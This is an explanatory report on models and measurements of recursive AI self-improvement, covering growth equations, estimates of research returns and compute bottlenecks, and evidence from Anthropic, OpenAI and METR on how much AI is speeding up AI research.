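AI systems improve their successors in discrete rounds, because a person or an AI system has to design, train and deploy each successor. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, each round could last months or years. Ord calls this length the generation time.

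Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

A toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both. In the model, AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which approaches four years but never exceeds it. The first ten doublings take 3.996 years, and the infinitely many that remain take about a day and a half in total.

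Shrinking generation times are not always enough to make A infinite in a finite time. If the rounds last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, their total length grows slowly but without limit. It takes more than 12,000 rounds to fill ten years, and enough further rounds would fill a hundred years or a thousand. Only a finite number of rounds can therefore finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite at every date.

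This holds however large the gains are. Ord imagines a system that multiplies its ability by 2<sup>A</sup> in every round, while the lengths of its rounds shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Its ability never reaches infinity by a fixed date. A second system adds only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on to its ability in successive rounds, but it does reach infinity by a fixed date because its rounds shrink very slightly faster.

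A minimum generation time therefore rules out singular growth. Suppose the computers in Solomonoff's model need at least a month for each round. The first five doublings take almost four years, as before. After that, speed doubles every month, which is exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that a round of improvement can take. Some rounds take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. But such changes affect a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the improvements would soon run out. In the worked example, each doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months, which is about how long it now takes to train a leading model. Developers could sustain that pace only by improving finished models or by training new ones much faster, and Chan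 and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can achieve.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of the feedback build up from one development cycle to the next if it is stronger, and fade if it is weaker. The length of the cycle eventually limits how fast they can build up, and rising difficulty can later end the build-up altogether. In the model, organisations that share their improvements can accelerate the field as a whole even if none of them could accelerate alone. A regulator who tested each company separately might miss this acceleration.

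### Where growth would stop

Ord combines these limits into a possible course of events. Progress starts exponential, at a speed set by human researchers. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall further, progress becomes exponential again, at a faster speed set by machines. Finally, the systems approach some ceiling and progress levels off.

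An intelligence explosion could level off well below perfect intelligence. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic events. Long before AI reached that level, developers might hit the limits of silicon chips or neural networks. Training data might lack skills that nobody has written down. An explosion might also stall because the system that started it was not good enough. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, and people planning for the aftermath have no good reason to assume that the resulting AI would be all-knowing.

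How much software can still improve matters as much as whether r is above 1. In the standard equation, the pace of progress increases tenfold when A grows by a factor of 10<sup>1/(λ−β)</sup>. In the worked example, where λ−β is 0.39, that is about 370-fold, far less than the roughly 12 orders of magnitude that Forethought thinks software could still gain. If λ−β were 0.05, A would have to grow by 20 orders of magnitude. Progress would still accelerate, but software would reach its limits long before the pace was ten times as fast.

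### Feedback through the rest of the economy

The models described so far cover only software research. Davidson and colleagues worked with the economists Halperin, Houlden and Korinek to build a growth model that adds feedback from other fields of research and from the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research and more chips.

The economic feedback is weak today because machines need workers. A company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output. Once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, the company can add labour by buying chips. According to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar in output.

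In the model, whether an economy is past this threshold depends on labour's share of income, how strongly returns diminish in each field of research, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough. Long-run economic growth would double at 8%, which would be hard to overlook but would happen when the economy was already most of the way to the threshold.

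Automating chip research contributes several times as much to accelerating growth as automating the production of ordinary goods and services, because chip research has had unusually high returns. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, or nearly five doublings of power for each doubling of investment. An economy could therefore reach explosive growth even if r for software alone were below 1.

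The 13% figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that doing more of one task can make up for doing less of another. Under that assumption, if AI did a thousand times as much work on 13% of tasks, total output would rise about 2.5-fold, and still more AI would raise it further. If people instead had to complete the other 87% of tasks for every unit of output, moving workers over from the automated tasks would raise output by at most about 15%, however much AI there was. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that bottlenecks of this sort exist and make growth from AI gradually slow.

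Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important but argue that AI could still cause explosive growth if it took over new tasks fast enough, since no bottleneck would then last long. Chan and colleagues find this possible in principle but say there are no data on which tasks would be hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation has no bottlenecks. It also has no minimum generation time, so Ord's argument applies to its final stage, but not to the acceleration before it. The timing depends heavily on the starting point, and an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to approach such growth.

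### Limits on working in parallel

The standard equation also sets no limit on how much a larger workforce can speed up progress, which seems to be a problem only when the workforce becomes enormous. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. At any moment, the tools that exist limit how many researchers can do useful work together. In his example, engineers are trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many join the team, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator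 would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools of this kind parallelization technology.

He sees two reasons for such a limit in AI research. First, experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each experiment. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find, which gets harder as their numbers grow.

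The outcome depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

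If r for software has been below 1 in the past, there is no explosion from software alone in Trammell's model either. If it has been above 1, we can't tell whether software alone could cause an explosion without knowing how quickly parallelization technology improves, which hardly anyone has studied.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion of technology. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. He expects this to cause a large, one-time increase in the limit when machines take over research. But identical copies also make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than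 any human team.

Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

### What the equations can settle

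A model can show that two beliefs are inconsistent. For example, someone who accepts the standard equation and thinks r for software is well below 1 can't also expect software research to accelerate by itself on a fixed stock of chips. Models also help researchers decide what to measure. Before Ord and Trammell, few people had a reason to track generation times or the number of AI agents that can usefully work together.

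Measurements of AI progress can't settle whether an explosion will happen without an assumption about how the feedback will continue. Ord shows that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so slow growth in one period can be followed by faster growth in another. Suppose a company reports monthly gains of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If the gains keep rising by ten percentage points a month, growth is super-exponential but never becomes infinite, although in the standard equation the same three figures point to singular growth. Estimates of r above 1 are still evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than the equation suggests. The measurements are also rough, and when r is close to 1, small errors can reverse the conclusion.

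It is also unclear what A should measure. Chess programs have improved steadily on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But the scale is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, could in theory become infinite, but that would mean only that the system never failed at the kinds of tasks in the test.

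Economists have checked these equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, so the past offers little guidance about growth as fast as the models describe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists work still to do, including measuring the returns to research outside steady growth, modelling several fields of research together, and modelling the "taste" that lets good researchers choose promising problems. The equations also have no term for a company deciding to pause or a government forcing it to.

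How fast growth gets before it stops matters more for governments than whether it could ever become infinite. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

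## Historical data on the returns to AI research effort

Under the growth equation, fully automated software research keeps accelerating only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Nobody can yet measure r for automated research, so economists estimate it from past data on human researchers. Most central estimates for AI are somewhat above 1, but the ranges are wide enough that the true value could easily be below 1.

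### How researchers estimate r

The basic method gives a rough estimate of r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months, meaning that it needed half as much compute to reach a given accuracy. The number of people publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months, so efficiency doubled about 1.45 times for each doubling of researchers. These figures come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure what research produces. The same division for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014 gives only 0.27, because research input grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%.

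The shortcut works only if both quantities have grown at steady rates for a long time. Erdil and colleagues tested it on the chess program Stockfish, whose playing strength has been recorded in detail since 2013. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to the whole record, they got an r of 0.83. The shortcut had therefore overstated r almost threefold, putting it above 1 instead of below.

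Most AI fields have no such record. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had a single average growth rate, which they combined with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. Their central estimate was 1.44, almost the same as the simple ratio. That agreement is not very reassuring, because one data point cannot show whether the equation fits the field.

Historical data also provide little information about λ and β separately. If research input and efficiency both grow smoothly, many pairs of values with the same ratio λ/β fit equally well. In the US figures, the two series move so closely together that 67 years of data are only about as informative as three would be for telling λ from β. Even an exact value of r would therefore not be enough to predict how fast an explosion would be, since its speed also depends on the difference between λ and β.

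A statistical test could not rule out that research input had no effect on productivity in the US economy. The same test did rule this out for the chess data, but developers may also have worked harder when progress looked promising, which would distort the estimate.

### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill applied this method to three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The table lists them alongside the 2024 estimates from Erdil and colleagues. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, except the one for chess, which is 95%.

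| Field | 2024 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Language models | none | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | none |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | none |
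| Chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | none |

Davidson and Houlden (2025) also used computer vision and chose a central value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Several of the estimates rely on the same measurement of progress in computer vision, so they are not fully independent.

The interval for language models lies entirely above 1, which seems to favour an explosion. But it covers only statistical uncertainty within the model, and the measure of research labour is crude. Ho and Whitfill describe that measure as the number of papers published in each subfield, while Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of authors, which is what Erdil and colleagues had counted. Either count requires deciding which papers belong to the field. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a neural network. These came largely from work on computer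 vision, which a count of language papers leaves out.

Ho and Whitfill think that a wider count of research inputs would probably raise r. Universities also contribute ideas, and their staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Including universities would therefore lower the measured growth in research input, so the same progress would imply a higher return.

They also tried a measure that combined OpenAI's staff with its compute. From late 2022, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models in general roughly tripled. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. These figures imply an r of about 0.96. For language models, switching from papers to company data halves the estimate, taking it from above 1 to below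 1.

### Does AI research need ever more compute?

In a software explosion the number of automated researchers rises while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a high r might not be enough.

Ho and Whitfill work out an intermediate case, in which extra researchers always help but cannot fully make up for a lack of compute. Labour accounts for only about a third of research input in their figures, so r falls to a third when labour grows alone. Their highest estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63, which puts all their estimates below 1. This correction would be unnecessary if researchers could easily replace compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but the loop would stall at almost any value of r if every advance needed a fixed amount of compute.

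Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can largely replace one input with the other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how each company's research compute per employee changed as wages and computing prices changed.

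Their estimate was 2.58 when they treated compute itself as the input. Compute had become far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had responded by using much more of it per employee. This suggests that the companies could substitute one for the other fairly easily.

The result reversed when they treated the input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading model. Leading models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though computing got cheaper. If researchers could have replaced the experiments, companies should have shifted spending towards staff, but the share spent on staff fell. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

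If the lower figure is right, a software explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion. More efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a more powerful leading model with the same chips, so the next experiments have to match a higher standard.

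Neither version is clearly correct. The simpler one has better data behind it, but if it were right, accounting for the size of leading models should not have changed the answer. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and confirm, which is a reason to take large experiments seriously. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. A constant advantage of this kind would not prevent a bottleneck, though. If a small test could always replace one a thousand times as large, the company could run a thousand times as many tests, but their number would still be fixed. To avoid the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

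The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate is also uncertain. In one of their checks, calculating compute prices differently reduced it from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

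Software progress could accelerate greatly before a compute bottleneck limited it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson notes that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour could still make software progress about 30 times as fast. A limit that arrived only after such a speed-up would be of little help to governments. A reader argued that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against a severe bottleneck in the simple model, but thought it weaker if progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments.

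Company records could settle much of this, especially records showing how each developer divided its compute each year between experiments, training and running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. Another test would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, but only a handful of companies have enough chips to run it at full scale.

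Whitfill does not consider his own result decisive. In a July 2026 note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, he and Tom Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They thought the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress was the most uncertain part of the loop.

### Two conditions for an explosion

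A company needs chips to run its automated researchers as well as to test ideas. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only the chips that run the researchers. In its model, an explosion happens only if both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (its output per unit of compute on those tasks) improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one cannot make up for slow improvement in the other.

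If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, the share of the work that still needs people shrinks too slowly, and progress eventually slows to the speed of the human tasks. Economists call this the Baumol effect and have long used it to explain why rapid progress in manufacturing does little to speed up work such as nursing.

Now suppose that capability improves quickly but efficiency does not. AI can do more and more kinds of task, but the company has the same chips, so it can run no more AI researchers than before and has to spread them over a wider range of work. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the progress made by this fixed workforce gradually slows.

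Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each condition, and both have to be above 1. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed set of tasks, while the staff at leading companies becomes about 2.4 times as large. This gives an efficiency return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), which means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace.

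Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli starts from the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then estimates how much work lies in longer tasks from the time skilled people took on 96 test tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After adjusting for how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest, he gets capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

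The capability figure depends on some limited data. None of the 96 tasks took people longer than 18.5 hours, although real research projects can last for months. Defining long tasks as those over one hour, instead of over four, would cut the central estimate to about 1.4.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability alone was sufficient in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

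An explosion in this sense means only that growth keeps accelerating in the long run, so it need not be fast. Returns of 1.07 would produce very little acceleration. Even if extra researchers never duplicated each other's work, efficiency would have to improve by about 15 orders of magnitude before progress became ten times as fast, and Forethought's central estimate is that software can improve by at most 12 orders of magnitude. Governments would therefore face no sudden change in some of the simulations that count as explosions, apart from the initial jump when AI took over the research.

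Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations, and better data on it would help most. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

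Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ more than tenfold. Falling prices for running openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, suggest a 3.2-fold improvement a year. If Tadepalli used that figure alone, efficiency returns would be about 1.4. Studies of language-model training and computer vision suggest yearly improvements of about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold. A fourth estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is about 9% a year and would put the returns at about 0.1. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the price data because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. But those data cover only a small number of models over less than two years.

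Staff growth is the next largest source of uncertainty, at only 11%. Across the whole AI sector, research and engineering staff grew by about 23% a year, and dividing by that figure would give efficiency returns above 4. It is hard to say which figure is right, because leading companies build on outside research, but much of the sector's work never contributes to a leading model.

Tadepalli's model does not cover every route to an explosion. If AI became much better than any human at choosing research projects, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency at that task. Human tasks never disappear completely in the model, so it cannot describe what happens after full automation. It also leaves out experiments, so it overstates the likelihood of an explosion if they turn out to be a serious bottleneck.

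### Which way the biases push

The most serious reason to think the historical estimates are too high is that compute grew throughout the period they cover. Some software improvements were valuable only because companies were training larger models. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. One reconstruction that Tadepalli uses accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale make up 2,700-fold of that, which leaves only a 2.6-fold gain from other improvements over 11 years. On a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the past suggests. It might not be as low as the 2.6-fold figure implies, since companies already have enough compute to benefit from new methods that work only at large scale.

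The estimates are also too low because most measure only the efficiency of a model's main training stage and ignore later improvements, such as fine-tuning or connecting the model to software tools. The staff counts include some of the researchers who made those improvements, so leaving out the gains makes research look less productive than it was. Counting those gains would raise r.

Measuring training efficiency rather than the cost of running a model could bias r in either direction, because nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Ho and Whitfill note that greater intelligence might be extremely valuable in research, which would raise r. But progress might turn out to be much slower when measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower r.

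Ho and Whitfill would think an intelligence explosion less likely if most past software progress came from better training data, because having more AI researchers might not make good data easier to produce. They add that AI could filter and check data and generate new problems, so progress through data could continue.

Full automation could enlarge a company's research workforce a thousandfold, which has no precedent in the historical data. Even at the leading AI companies, staff has only a little more than doubled each year. Extrapolating from this data probably makes the forecasts too fast, because the growth equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

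## Measurements and experiments on AI doing AI research

The historical estimates of r come from research that people did almost entirely themselves. By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the routine work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies published figures on it. AI's share of AI research is clearly growing fast, but how much this has sped up the research as a whole is much less certain. How much time decision-makers have depends on that overall speedup.

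### What the companies count

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) reports both figures, counting the lines that reached production and that company records could attribute to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. But the measure treats every line as equally important and leaves out the work of deciding what to build.

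The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the company would hardly have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

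A later Anthropic measure covers research and development more broadly. Favaro and Wright (2026), in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, tracked the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, but that was a stricter standard because it meant handing over tasks without checking the results.

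OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, its researchers' AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human total. Running time doesn't measure results, since an agent that spends six hours on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, a person had stepped in at least once. The agents did very little high-level planning.

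*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's second report, published in November, estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

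The 46% covers only tasks researchers chose to hand over. Researchers learn what agents are good at, which pushes the figure up, and they try harder tasks as the agents improve, which pushes it down. So the doubling since March doesn't mean agents can do twice as much of the company's research.

### Time horizons

Company figures are hard to compare because each company counts different things. METR's time horizon puts models from all developers on one scale. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks. They took about eight hours on one task, which was to speed up a trading-strategy testing program by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. METR then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the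 system a 50% chance of success.

Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-2, from 2019, managed tasks that take people about two seconds. Claude Opus 3 reached four minutes in March 2024. A year later, a successor reached 1.5 hours, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Favaro and Clark put the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven months in the earlier trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, similarly finds growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending and has less room to expand.

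AI capabilities can grow faster for reasons other than AI improving AI. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, before coding agents were widely used. Epoch links the change to the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which were new methods that people developed.

A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI system can do every job that takes a person 12 hours, since it fails half the time on tasks of that length. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time is always much shorter. That shorter length is more useful to a manager deciding what to hand over without review. Most of the tasks are software problems that, unlike much research, have clear criteria for success, so an agent can check its own work.

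METR is also running out of difficult tasks. Its January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that gains are still rapid and are getting harder to measure. The time horizon could stop being informative to officials who rely on it for warning just as AI takes on projects lasting weeks.

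### Test scores, trials and surveys

An AI system can pass a test without producing usable work. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Leading models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum in two years. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush whose title gives its finding, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and main is the official version. Passing the tests shows that the code works, but other engineers must also be able to understand it and build on it. In late 2025, many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', but by mid-2026 many thought it was about as good.

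Randomised trials avoid this problem by measuring how long real work takes. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the result doesn't show how current AI affects developers' speed. But the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

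METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but some developers who expected the most from AI no longer took part, because they would have had to do some tasks without it. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is likely to be too low. The developers were also working on their own projects, so the trial is only indirect evidence about research at an AI company.

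Because trials have become harder to run, companies have relied more on surveying their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

METR has been sceptical of such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR (2026) has since run its own survey and considers the method flawed but useful. METR asked people separately about their speed and the value of their output, since someone who finishes a task in a quarter of the time may have picked an easier or less important task. METR worries most that people cannot answer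 complicated numerical questions accurately.

### Tests of research judgement

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make the training code for a small AI system run faster without changing the result. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating them as savings in real training runs.

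Another Anthropic experiment left more choices to the agents, which had to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched the weak model's performance, and 100% meant that it performed as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers worked for about a week and reached 23%. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models.

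Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in records of its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

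Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so those percentages don't mean that the models had better judgement than the researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The comparison is more useful for tracking models over time, and it shows that they improved.

Chan and colleagues also cite work in which models were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. This judgement is probably easiest to learn where results are quick and clear. Developers can test whether an idea for training a model more efficiently works, so they can train AI on many past results, whereas the value of a proposal for making AI safer may be disputed for years. AI could therefore become good at choosing experiments that raise measured capability while remaining poor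 at choosing research that makes AI safer.

### Why automating more tasks does not speed up research equally

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half planning, discussing and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic has reached this limit, because people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The company now has Claude review every change as well, which may move the bottleneck elsewhere.

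In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa considered why Anthropic's eightfold increase in code might have come with a much smaller gain in research. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. It may also speed up some coding more than twentyfold, but mostly for programs that are only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. Researchers might even write useless code because they enjoy working with AI. Kwa says that the analysis is his own and that others at METR disagree with it.

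If researchers became faster, AI progress would speed up by less, because research also depends on compute for experiments. Estimates of this effect differ widely. Kwa guesses that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they would need to be around five times as productive. Anthropic has said that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observes.

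The disagreement changes what the staff survey implies. If Anthropic's researchers were four times as productive in March, AI had already more than doubled the company's pace of progress according to Kwa's figure, but was nowhere near doubling it according to Anthropic's own. Redwood Research doubts the survey result and argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

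### How much faster progress has become

In 2026 METR tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, with access to internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier pace.

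Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

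METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make very important contributions by itself to the most critical parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

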